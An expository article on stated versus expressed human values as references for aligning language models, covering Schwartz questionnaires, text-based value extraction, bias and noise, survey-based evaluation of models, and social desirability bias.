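# Stated and Expressed Values as References for AI Alignment

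## Two records of what people value

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Much of this work now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which people ask for advice as well as facts. To tell whether a model's advice fits human values, its developers need a record of those values. They can ask people what they value, usually with a questionnaire, or infer it from what people write for other purposes. The two methods can give different results for the same people.

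*Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) compares the values that 152 psychology students in New Zealand reported with those expressed in their life stories. In 2020, the students filled in a standard values questionnaire and described seven central events from their lives, and the researchers counted the value-related words in the stories. Universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, ranked third among ten values on the questionnaire but sixth in the stories, where it accounted for about 5% of the value words. Achievement, meaning success by society's standards, rose from sixth on the questionnaire to third in the stories. Benevolence, care for the people one is close to, ranked first in both.

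Suppose a developer wants an assistant that weighs values as these students do, and a student asks it whether to take a well-paid job at a company with a poor environmental record. An assistant built on the questionnaire would give the environment more weight than personal success, while one built on the stories would give it less. Recruiting more students would make both rankings more precise, but there is no reason to expect it to make them agree. The developer would still have to decide how much to trust each record.

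### Stated values, expressed values and choices

A model's *reference* is the record that developers train it towards or score it against. Researchers already use survey answers as references. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, steer a model's advice towards each user's questionnaire results. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports training a model further on survey-style statements of values. Other researchers compare a model's replies with average human answers to the World Values Survey, a repeated international poll. Libovický (2026) examines the weaknesses of this practice in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*.

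*Stated values* are the values people report when asked about them directly. *Expressed values* are the values a reader infers from text that people wrote for another purpose. The format of the writing doesn't affect this distinction, so an essay on "what I value most" is evidence of stated values, just as a questionnaire is. A post about a neighbour who shovelled snow for the whole street is evidence of expressed values, because the writer meant to tell a story and also showed admiration for helpfulness. The students' life stories are evidence of expressed values too, because the researchers asked about events and didn't mention values in the instructions.

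Some datasets mix stated and expressed values. In one, 767 people each wrote two essays, the first about their values and the second about what they had done in the past seven days. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues combined each person's two essays to test a method of reading values from text, so the resulting scores reflect both stated and expressed values.

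*Revealed preferences* are preferences that an observer infers from choices, such as what someone buys, gives away or gives up. They may differ from what the person says or writes. Someone can rate the environment highly on a survey, post about it every week and still fly every month. Researchers now use the same vocabulary for machines. *Mind the Gap* (2026) is about the "stated-revealed preference gap" in language models. Writing and choosing overlap somewhat, because publishing a post is itself an act, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues explicitly treat text as a behaviour of its author. But a person gives up much less by writing in favour of generosity than by donating, which is reason enough to keep the two kinds of evidence apart.

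### Schwartz's values and the questionnaires that measure them

Most studies that compare these records rely on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It treats values as broad goals that guide people across situations, and holds that people differ mainly in how they rank them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) traces these goals to three requirements of human survival: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive and do well. Because everyone faces these requirements, people in different cultures should recognise the same values.

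The theory arranges the values in a circle. One action can serve neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, but opposite values, such as power and universalism, conflict. Two contrasts summarise the circle: self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, with hedonism usually nearby) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition). The arrangement can be tested. If religious people score highest on tradition, the correlation between religiosity and the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle to its lowest point, which is in fact hedonism. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into ten values or, in the refined theory, nineteen.

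The table lists the original ten with the New Zealand students' results, in the order of their questionnaire ratings.

| Value | Goal | Mean rating (1–6) | Share of value words in life stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | 5.22 | 31% |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 5.03 | 11% |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 4.96 | 5% |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.89 | 17% |
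| Security | Safety and stability | 4.51 | 5% |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 4.47 | 12% |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 4.44 | 8% |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | 4.37 | 3% |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | 3.24 | 2% |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 2.76 | 5% |

Schwartz built two main kinds of questionnaire. One, the Schwartz Value Survey, presents 57 abstract terms, each with a short gloss, and asks how important each is as a guiding principle in the respondent's life. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest relative to those. The score for a value is the average rating of the terms that measure it.

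The Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, describes people instead. A typical item is "It is important to her to have a good time", and the respondent marks how much this person resembles them. The older survey assumes that people hold abstract values and can report them, while the PVQ assumes only that they can recognise their own values in somebody else. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), asking about similarity also puts less pressure on respondents to give the answer that sounds good. The PVQ comes in versions of 21, 40 and 57 items, and the European Social Survey used the shortest from 2002. The successor to that version has 20 one-sentence, gender-neutral items, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) print in full in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*.

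Scoring the 21-item version takes four steps, which the German social science institute GESIS sets out:

1. Code the answers from 1 ("Very much like me") to 6 ("Not like me at all").
2. Reverse them, by subtracting each from 7, so that a higher number means a more important value.
3. Average the items that belong to each value: three for universalism, two for every other.
4. Subtract the person's own average across all 21 items.

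The last step is *centring*, which subtracts a respondent's average over all the items from their raw score for each value. In an invented example, Ana answers "Like me" to both achievement items, which gives her a raw achievement score of 5. But she rates nearly everyone in the questionnaire as similar to her, and her average over all the items is 5.2, so her centred score is 5 − 5.2 = −0.2. Ben answers "Somewhat like me" to both achievement items, which gives him a raw score of 4. His average is only 3.4, so his centred score is +0.6. Ana has the higher raw score, but achievement ranks above average among Ben's priorities and slightly below average among hers.

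Schwartz defends centring by arguing that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and that some people use the high end of any scale. But centring discards information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person who rates every value low may not care much about guiding principles at all, while someone with a high average may be more value-driven in general. After centring, the two can look identical. Centring also changes research findings. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi cite, power correlates with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.57 when researchers centre the ratings and at −0.25 when they leave them raw. Poole and Jahanbakhsh centre their users' profiles, so their system uses each user's relative priorities and has no measure of how strongly the user holds values overall. Developers who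 use stated values therefore make a choice about the reference before they consider any text.

### Reading values from text

Researchers first coded texts by hand, which works for parliamentary speeches but is impractical for millions of posts. Counting words scales better. An early list had three words for each of the ten values. The Personal Values Dictionary of Ponizovskiy and colleagues, which Fischer and colleagues used on the life stories, has 1,068 words in total. Its makers collected candidates from a map of value terms, Schwartz's own questionnaires and the 20,000 most common words in a large web collection. Experts assigned each candidate to one value or discarded it, which left 2,570. The makers then kept only the words that tended to occur alongside others of the same value in at least two of four collections of blogs, essays and fiction.

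To score a text, a program counts how often each value's words appear and adjusts for the author's overall use of value words, much as centring does for ratings. The assumption is that people mention what matters to them. "Safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security, because both suggest that the author is thinking about safety.

Counting words can misidentify a writer's values. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, show a blog passage in which the writer mentions picking up some money, which the dictionary counts towards power, and calls a classmate "friendly", which it counts towards the writer's own values. The dictionary misses the writer's delight at a teacher's praise, which plainly concerns achievement, because none of the listed words occurs. The word lists also differ in length, with 85 words for security and 140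 for self-direction. So the percentages in the table above depend partly on the dictionary, and universalism's 5% is not on the same scale as its rating of 4.96. Comparing rank orders is safer, though word lists influence those too.

A *value classifier* is a program or language model that labels the values in a piece of text. It usually learns from examples that people have labelled. The better designs detect both whether a passage concerns a value and whether it supports or opposes that value, while the dictionary detects only the first. The labelling instructions in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) give the example "I never went to church", which concerns tradition but contradicts it. Ye and colleagues' method covers both relevance and direction. A language model first breaks a blog into short self-contained statements, such as a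 belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, with extra training for the task, estimates whether each statement bears on a given value. If it does, the statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, and the blogger's score for the value is the average over those statements. On test items, the second model judged relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction correctly 91.5% of the time.

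Ye and colleagues then ran both their method and the dictionary on 791 blogs. For each of the four broad groups of values, the two methods' scores correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They take this as support for their method because the signs mostly match the theory, but it is better evidence that the values found in people's writing depend heavily on who or what reads it.

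The newest approach is to give a general language model the definitions of the values and ask it for labels. Judging those labels requires comparing them with human readers' labels, but human readers disagree. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 social media posts for nineteen values, after training and a qualifying test. Two people's ratings of the same post correlated at 0.20 on average. They note that this measure understates agreement when a post expresses almost nothing, but the figure is still low. Agreement is higher on an easier task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people who each picked a single main value for a short Russian text chose the same one 62% of the time.

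Language models do fairly well compared with these readers. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, an off-the-shelf model agreed with individual raters less (0.17) than they agreed with one another, but it agreed with them more (0.29) after training on the least disputed posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that a language model came closer to the average rating than individual raters did, with a typical error of 1.45 against 1.74. This is easier than it sounds, because each person's rating includes personal quirks that averaging reduces. Some of these quirks follow a pattern. For eight of the nineteen values, Epstein and colleagues found that how strongly raters held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If most readers share such a leaning, the average keeps it, and so does a model that learns from the average.

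### Bias and noise

Errors that average away and errors that stay put need separate treatment, and a simple model of measurement does this:

measured value = true value + systematic bias + random noise

Noise differs from one sample to the next and averages to zero. Bias pushes every sample the same way. The usual summary of how wrong a measurement is likely to be is the mean squared error, the average of (measured value − true value)². The difference inside the brackets is bias plus noise, and its square is bias² + 2 × bias × noise + noise². Since noise averages to zero, the middle term drops out, and the average of noise² is the variance of the noise. That leaves:

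mean squared error = bias² + variance

A larger sample shrinks the variance and leaves the bias where it was.

In a hypothetical country, 50% of adults put fairness to strangers above personal success. A survey of 1,000 people finds about 58%, because some respondents give the more admirable answer. Its bias is 8 points and its standard error, the typical size of the noise, is 1.6 points. A second team runs a classifier over posts by ten million people and finds 30%, because people post about their promotions more than about justice. The bias is 20 points and the standard error is about a hundredth of a point. The survey's mean squared error is 8² + 1.6², or about 67, and the text sample's is 20² plus almost nothing, or about 400. The survey is therefore typically off by about 8 points and the text by 20, although the text comes from ten thousand times as many people. With these biases, the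 survey would have the smaller mean squared error with as few as eight respondents.

If the survey had instead exaggerated by 25 points, the posts would be the better guide. A developer needs evidence from outside the two records to tell how biased each one is. The records in the example would lie 28 points apart whether the survey were 8 points too high and the text 20 too low, or the survey were 28 points too high and the text exactly right.

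A model that matches a record reproduces the record's bias. Training that penalises squared error pulls a model's answer towards the average of its data, which is the true value plus the bias. A model trained on the survey would therefore approach 58%, and one trained on the posts would approach 30%. More data would only bring each model closer to its biased figure. Scoring models against a record also rewards bias. Against the survey, a model that gave the true 50% would appear to be 8 points off, while a model that reproduced the exaggerated 58% would get a perfect score.

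In psychological measurement, a *reliable* test gives consistent results across times, contexts and raters, while a *valid* test measures what it is supposed to measure (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). High reliability is easy to mistake for validity. One measure of reliability is internal consistency, which is how strongly the items for one value correlate. Schwartz reports an average of 0.57 for the 21-item questionnaire, which has only two or three items per value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues report 0.94 for their dictionary, using a somewhat different calculation. The higher figure means that the words for a value tend to appear together, but scores based on them could still be a poor measure of how much the author cares about that value. Individuals' scores from text are not especially stable either. Among 1,235 bloggers who wrote in both 2003 and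 2004, a person's adjusted dictionary scores in one year correlated with those in the next at only 0.32 on average. This noise cancels out in a large population but is a serious problem for inferring one user's values from their posts.

Text may be a biased record of what people value. Fischer and colleagues suspect that achievement rose in the life stories because the episodes people remember as central often involve proving themselves. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people avoid talking about power in front of an audience. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a language model predict 20 people's questionnaire answers from a month of their casual chats with a bot. The model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, but these errors count as bias in the chats only if the questionnaire was right.

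The error model also assumes that a true value exists, and people dispute what it would be. When Sommer and colleagues tested the new European questionnaire on refugees from Ukraine, several said that the war had changed them and asked the interviewers whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now. The designers added the word "now" to the instructions.

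## Training and scoring models against survey answers

Researchers usually take a country's stated values from an existing survey, most often the World Values Survey (WVS). The WVS has run since 1981, and current model studies mostly use the wave of 2017 to 2022. In that wave, interviewers ask a sample of residents in each country about 250 questions on subjects such as religion, work, gender roles, migration and democracy. They record each answer as a number, often on a scale from 1 to 10. The samples that Libovický used range from 1,200 people in Czechia to 3,036 in China. Each respondent has a weight, which corrects for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. If young men are half as common in the sample as in the country, each young man's answer counts roughly double.

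The WVS became a common baseline because its users know which population the answers describe, which is rarely true of scraped posts, and because it asks the same questions everywhere, with official translations. A tester can therefore put one question to a model and compare the reply with answers from Jordan, Mexico and Germany. Nine of the 25 earlier studies in Libovický's overview used the WVS.

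The WVS is popular, but *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) points out that models have very likely seen its questions and published results during training, so a model's answers may match the survey partly from memory. The paper also cites research that found the survey's value measures hard to compare across countries outside rich democracies. It uses the European Social Survey instead, whose latest wave questioned 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The European survey includes the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire, which earlier research found more comparable across countries. Neither survey's weights can correct for respondents who give answers that make them look good.

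### From answers to a distance

Researchers first decide which survey questions make sense to ask a model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) dropped items about the respondent's health, life satisfaction and local political parties, leaving 101 questions. Libovický kept 143 and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. These changes lose a little of the advantage of asking models and people identically worded questions.

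The comparison itself takes four steps:

1. For each answer option, add up the weights of the respondents who chose it, and divide by the total weight of everyone who gave a substantive answer.
2. Put the question and its options to the model. Testers ask once, ask many times and count the answers, or read off the probability that the model gives each option.
3. Measure the distance between the human shares and the model's shares.
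4. Average the distances over all the questions.

For step 3, Wedgwood and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance* when the options have an order. It measures how much of one distribution someone would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Here are invented answers to a question about how important religion is in life:

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
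| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The distance compares running totals of the shares, added from left to right. Among people, the totals after the first three options are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. For model A they are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The differences are 0.20, 0.10 and 0, which sum to 0.30. The largest possible sum is 3, which occurs when all the people's answers are at one end of the scale and all the model's are at the other, so the normalised distance is 0.30 / 3 = 0.10. Model B's running totals are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70, so its distance is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20.

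Model B is twice as far away because it moves a fifth of the population from "very" to "not at all", while model A only shifts people to neighbouring options. A simpler measure, *total variation*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is 0.20 for both models. It suits questions whose options have no order. The Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergences, which other researchers use, also ignore how far apart the options are. The choice of measure can matter a good deal. Across Libovický's tests, Kullback–Leibler divergence and the squared difference between average answers correlated at 0.83 for one model, Mistral, but at only 0.28 for another, Llama 3.

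Wedgwood and colleagues ask the model only once, and a single answer cannot match a divided population. Even the best single answer for the people in the table, "rather important", would be 0.27 away from them. The average distances in the study, between 0.27 and 0.35, therefore include a part that no model could have removed.

The best single answer under this measure is always the median, so the score favours a model that takes the population's middle position. Wightman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared one answer per model with each respondent separately. Of the ten models they tested, the two they singled out for answering near the midpoint of the scale, Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model, had the highest agreement scores.

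### Training on value ratings

Survey questions can also be used to train models. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* created 594 short descriptions of the ten Schwartz values, such as a statement about setting oneself high standards, and combined them with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 questions, each with an answer from 1 to 6. The study then recorded how three small open models (Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B) rated every description. For one value at a time, it replaced the model's ratings for that value with 1, kept its ratings for the other nine, and trained a copy of the model on the result.

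None of these ratings came from human respondents, so the experiment tests only whether survey ratings are an effective way to change a model. It does not test whether real people's ratings would be good targets.

Training worked well within the survey format. On new descriptions of the chosen value, ratings fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on the six-point scale, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56. But a model can change its survey answers without changing its other behavior, so the researchers also used two other tasks.

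The first used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer recently got out of debt and refuses a struggling friend a large loan. Someone who cares a lot about security would side with the writer, and someone who cares little about it would side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with its main value and the verdicts that strong and weak commitments to that value would favour. Two people checked 290 posts and found the labels mostly reasonable, rating the value labels 4.10 out of 5 and the verdict labels 4.38.

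If training on the survey changes the model's judgement, a copy trained to rate security low should move towards the friend's side. The researchers' measure adds the probability that this verdict gains, subtracts any that the opposite verdict gains, and gives half credit for a neutral verdict. They compared each copy with a control trained the same way on unaltered ratings. The average gain was 5.1 percentage points for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3. Probability that moves between opposite verdicts counts twice, so even Qwen3's gain could come from a shift of about nine points, which would reverse the verdict only in fairly close cases. Still, two alternative methods that used the same descriptions produced much smaller average gains, between −3.6 and 1.2.

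Conformity didn't transfer. Its survey ratings fell, yet the verdicts of all three models moved slightly the wrong way. About three quarters of the conformity descriptions contained words of restraint such as "follow" or "obey", while descriptions of most other values used more active verbs such as "choose" and "pursue". When the researchers rewrote the conformity descriptions in active terms, all three gains became positive (2.0 to 3.6 points). Rewriting universalism in terms of restraint changed Qwen3's gain from 14.6 to −11.8. Developers who train a model on a questionnaire therefore train it on the phrasing as well as the values, and two sets of items that both seem to measure universalism could have opposite effects on the model's advice.

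The second task was MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the player earns points and can do harm along the way. When trained to rate achievement low, all three models had lower game scores, by 3.1 to 9.6, and committed somewhat fewer violations. When trained to rate power low, Llama 3.1 committed more violations and the other two models committed fewer. The researchers attribute this to a difference between their survey items, which describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, and the games, which record power-seeking and its harmful side effects. This is a validity problem, because the word "power" covered two different things.

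### Steering with one person's profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh started with a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who filled in the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. From the answers, they picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

For each request, the system rates how relevant each value is (0, 0.5 or 1) and multiplies that rating by the user's centred score, so irrelevant values have no effect. In a simplified, invented example, a user asks about the well-paid job at a polluting company. Universalism and achievement have relevance 1 and security has 0.5, and the user's centred scores are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The products are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3. The system then instructs the model to favour universalism and security in its advice and to give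 achievement less priority.

GPT-4o-mini rated which values each reply expressed. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile, where 1 means both rank the values in the same order. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.13 without personalisation, and telling it the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics didn't change the score. Giving it the full value profile raised the score to 0.29, and giving it only the selected values raised it to 0.37. Adding extra training for each value raised it to 0.52. Users who put power or achievement first got the poorest match under every method. The researchers suspect that the models' cautious, prosocial defaults work against these values. If so, a survey-based system would match some users' values less closely than others', even if the questionnaires measured them perfectly.

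Human readers noticed a much smaller change. Fifty-one people each rated the values in ten replies, half of them ordinary and half written with the selected values in the prompt. On a six-point scale, ratings of the selected values rose from 4.44 to 4.62, a gain of 0.19 before rounding (p = .031), while ratings of the other values didn't change. The ordinary replies already expressed the selected values about 1.2 points more strongly than irrelevant ones, because the request itself brought them up, so steering added about a sixth of that difference. Readers didn't rate the values in replies from the best-scoring method, so its score of 0.52 depends on GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings correlated with people's at 0.48. The researchers also didn't ask users whether advice tailored to their own profile suited them better, because an answer would mix value agreement with other qualities of a reply.

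A general profile may also not be the right thing to steer by. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaires from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked them which values should take priority in specific situations. The questionnaire profiles only weakly recovered those priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's relevance step lets different values matter in different situations, but the user's ranking of any two values stays fixed. The case for the questionnaire is practical. It takes a few minutes, the user knows what they are disclosing, and it applies to requests the user has never made before.

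### Question format and answer order

The same model can get different scores on the same survey depending on how the questions are presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time. They listed the answer options in one order and then in reverse, and asked for either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

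Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. That finding came from forced choices between two options. They also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Forcing a choice can expose a leaning that a neutral answer would hide, so the first result still has some value. But a leaning that disappears when the model can choose a neutral answer is weak evidence of a deep hierarchy of values.

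Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) found in *Break the Checkbox* the same fragility with WVS questions. Reversing the answer options usually changed a model's agreement with a country's answers by 3 to 15 points out of 100, and sometimes by more. GPT-4's agreement with the United States fell from 74 to 49. They argue that open questions give a more accurate picture, because the ordinary multiple-choice format gave the best match in only three to five of 15 combinations of model and country, depending on the language of the prompt. But they compared four formats, so a format no better or worse than the rest would give the best match about a quarter of the time. They also used only ten questions, so each is worth a tenth of the score. Their results are good evidence that format matters, but they don't do much to establish which format is best.

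How testers get answers from the model has an equally large effect. Libovický asked Mistral to reason step by step before each answer and sampled many answers. The mean squared difference from average American answers was 0.022, similar to the differences between Western countries. When he kept the reasoning but took only the model's most likely output, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran (0.069). He recommends at least 100 samples, while most earlier studies used one to ten.

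Wedgwood and colleagues show that the models of 2026 have the same problem, because their scores depend on how the question is framed. They compared each model's plain English answers with its answers under three kinds of prompt. When the prompt mentioned that the user came from a certain country, GPT-5.4 moved closer to that country's WVS answers by only 0.007 on average. The gain was 0.031 when the prompt told the model to answer as if it came from there, and 0.073 when it asked how someone from the country would answer. The last prompt asks for a forecast, so a good score shows that the model knows something about people in that country, but it is little evidence of the values the model would apply when advising one of them. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and very small for Britain, Canada and the United States.

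Defenders of surveys can fairly reply that the order of options and the number of points on a scale affect people's answers too. Survey researchers have long known this and still use surveys, with precautions. A tester can rotate the options and average the results, which turns much of the order effect into noise. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and deliberately try to break their own findings. Open questions are harder to score because someone has to read the replies and assign them to a position. Kabir and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and its readings matched their own in 96% of 200 cases, but the disagreements were mostly about God, homosexuality and abortion, where values differ most. Kabir and colleagues still regard surveys as useful material for training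 models.

### Average agreement and the links between answers

A model can match a population's average answer to every question and still combine those answers in ways the population doesn't. Suppose half of a country agrees that religion should play a larger role in society, and half agrees that mothers of young children should stay at home. If these are largely the same people, the country has a religious conservative group and a secular liberal one. If the two answers are unrelated, it has no such groups. The averages would be identical in both cases, so scoring a model question by question would not show which country it matched.

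Libovický tests for this by treating each conversation with a model as one respondent. He computes the correlation between every pair of answers, does the same for the people in the survey, and measures how far apart the two tables of correlations are. Any two of the countries he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the models were between 1.1 and 2.1 away from the human data. Mistral's average answers were the closest, matching those of Americans, but its correlations were 1.62 away from theirs, and its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are. Setups with closer averages tended to have correlations further from the human data, although the relationship was modest (about −0.39).

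This matters most for a developer who wants a model to reason from one of a user's views to another, or to stand in for a varied population. A model that overstates how closely views are correlated would assume that a churchgoer holds all the opinions common among churchgoers. This matters little to someone who only wants the national average on one question. The test covered only four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, and separate conversations with one model aren't obviously comparable to separate people. The test also needs many answers from the same person. The WVS has each respondent's answers to well over a hundred questions, but few collections of posts offer anything similar.

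### Differences within countries

A national average can also be a poor guide to individual residents' answers. Wightman and colleagues therefore put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models, 20 times each, and computed how closely each model's most common answers matched those of each of the 50,116 respondents. The agreement score for one question is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the respondent's, with the distance expressed as a fraction of the scale.

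Averaged over the models, agreement was 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians, the largest gap between countries. Gaps between demographic groups were smaller. People who lived comfortably on their household income agreed with the models more than those who found it very difficult, by 0.04. Protestants agreed more than Muslims, by 0.05, and people with more education agreed more than those with less. Tuning a model to a country's average could improve its national score without narrowing any of the gaps between these groups.

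The same data provide a good argument for national comparisons. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual agreement, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics together, including age, education, income and religion. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of these characteristics, so they evidently reflect more than some countries having more graduates or more religious people.

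The balance also depends on which questions count as being about values. On the 21 Schwartz items alone, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models. The full set includes opinions on topics such as same-sex couples and gender equality, which may reflect a country's politics and media as well as its people's basic priorities. Country and all 15 characteristics together left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model, so a developer who knows a user's nationality, age, income and religion still knows rather little about how well the model fits that user. This is consistent with Poole and Jahanbakhsh's finding that demographic details did not improve the match with users' profiles.

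When a survey average is misleading, a developer can often use the individual answers instead. The developer can then compare a model with Bulgarian graduates or Swedish pensioners as easily as with whole nations, provided the sample includes enough of them. Yao and colleagues found that restricting a sample to some subgroups shifts the estimate of a community's values, which supports using broad samples with any kind of record.

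### Advertising data with a survey yardstick

Some researchers want to replace surveys as training data because surveys are expensive and fewer people now answer them. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built the ALPHA50M dataset from about 1.5 million advertisements on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. Meta publishes a breakdown of each advertisement's audience by age, gender and US state. The researchers adjusted these figures for the size of each group and treated the result as a sign of interest. They turned the data into 50 million training examples in which a model has to, for instance, predict which group an advertisement appeals to or rewrite it for a different group.

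They describe this as learning from actions, but the figures record who saw an advertisement. That depends on both people's interests and whom the advertiser chose to target, so the data also reflect marketers' beliefs about groups such as young women or Texans. Seeing an advertisement is weaker evidence of people's values than making a purchase or a donation.

To show that the advertising data reflect opinions, the researchers compared them with Pew Research Center surveys. For each pair of US regions, they measured how similar the advertising patterns were and how similar the survey answers were. The two similarities correlated at 0.87 across pairs of regions and at 0.65 across pairs of age and gender groups. These correlations are strong, but they are between groups, so they don't show that one person's advertising history reveals that person's values.

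Survey questions also made up most of the trained models' evaluation. One test has 14,554 questions from 119 Pew surveys, and another includes 353 from the WVS. On the first, where 100 would be a perfect match with the public's answers, training raised the smallest model's score from 83.6 to 85.2 and the largest model's from 85.1 to 86.7. On surveys from March to August 2023, which the original models couldn't have seen in training, the gains over the corresponding chat models ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points. The improvements are small but fairly consistent, and suggest that advertising data contain some information about public opinion.

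This use of surveys is hard to avoid, because anyone who claims that behaviour reveals what the public thinks needs a separate measure of public opinion, for a known population and on known questions. But any bias in the survey answers then carries over into the models' grades.

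## What indirect questions show about survey honesty

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Survey researchers have tried to measure it for about seventy years. Much of their work uses *indirect elicitation*, meaning question designs that estimate how common a sensitive attitude is without requiring any respondent to admit it openly.

### Fooling others and fooling oneself

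People who give a flattering but false answer may know it is false, which psychologists call *impression management*, or they may believe it, which is called *self-deception*. Suppose two people both say they would welcome refugees next door. One knows she would object but doesn't want the interviewer to think badly of her. The other believes he is tolerant and would discover otherwise only when the family moved in. A more private survey might get the truth from the first person but not from the second, because he already believes his answer.

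Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, explain both cases with one theory. They argue that respondents distort an answer only when four conditions hold: they have an audience in mind, they think this audience could learn or guess their answer, they believe it prefers a particular answer, and they expect bad consequences if they don't give that answer. The audience may be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, the police, or the respondents themselves, so the theory also covers self-deception.

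The best way to measure the distortion is to compare answers with records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about potentially embarrassing matters such as poor grades, and checked their answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. False denials of poor performance were most common with the human interviewer. But Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, point out that false denials were still common in the other two groups, so removing the interviewer solved only part of the problem.

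Survey answers about voting also differ from official records. In 1952, 74% of respondents in the first American National Election Study said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Faulty memory and non-voters' lower willingness to take part in surveys probably each explain some of those 11 points.

Attitudes leave no such records, so researchers often compare survey modes instead. According to ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect*, a summary by an association of local government managers, the Pew Research Center found that people on the phone were 18 points more likely than people on the web to say they were satisfied with their family life, and 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. In an experiment within the European Social Survey, Jäckle and her co-authors found far more socially desirable answers by telephone than face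 to face. Interviewing people in person therefore doesn't necessarily distort answers more than phoning them, perhaps because people trust an interviewer they can see. These gaps show that at least one mode distorts the answers, but neither mode gives the true figure.

### List experiments

The *list experiment* hides each person's answer in a total. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Since the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their average counts should come from the extra statement:

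share endorsing the sensitive statement = mean count with the long list − mean count with the short list

Suppose the short list gives a mean of 1.80 and the long list a mean of 2.10. The difference of 0.30 implies that 30% endorse the sensitive statement. If only 20% endorse it when asked directly, 10% of the population seems to be hiding its view.

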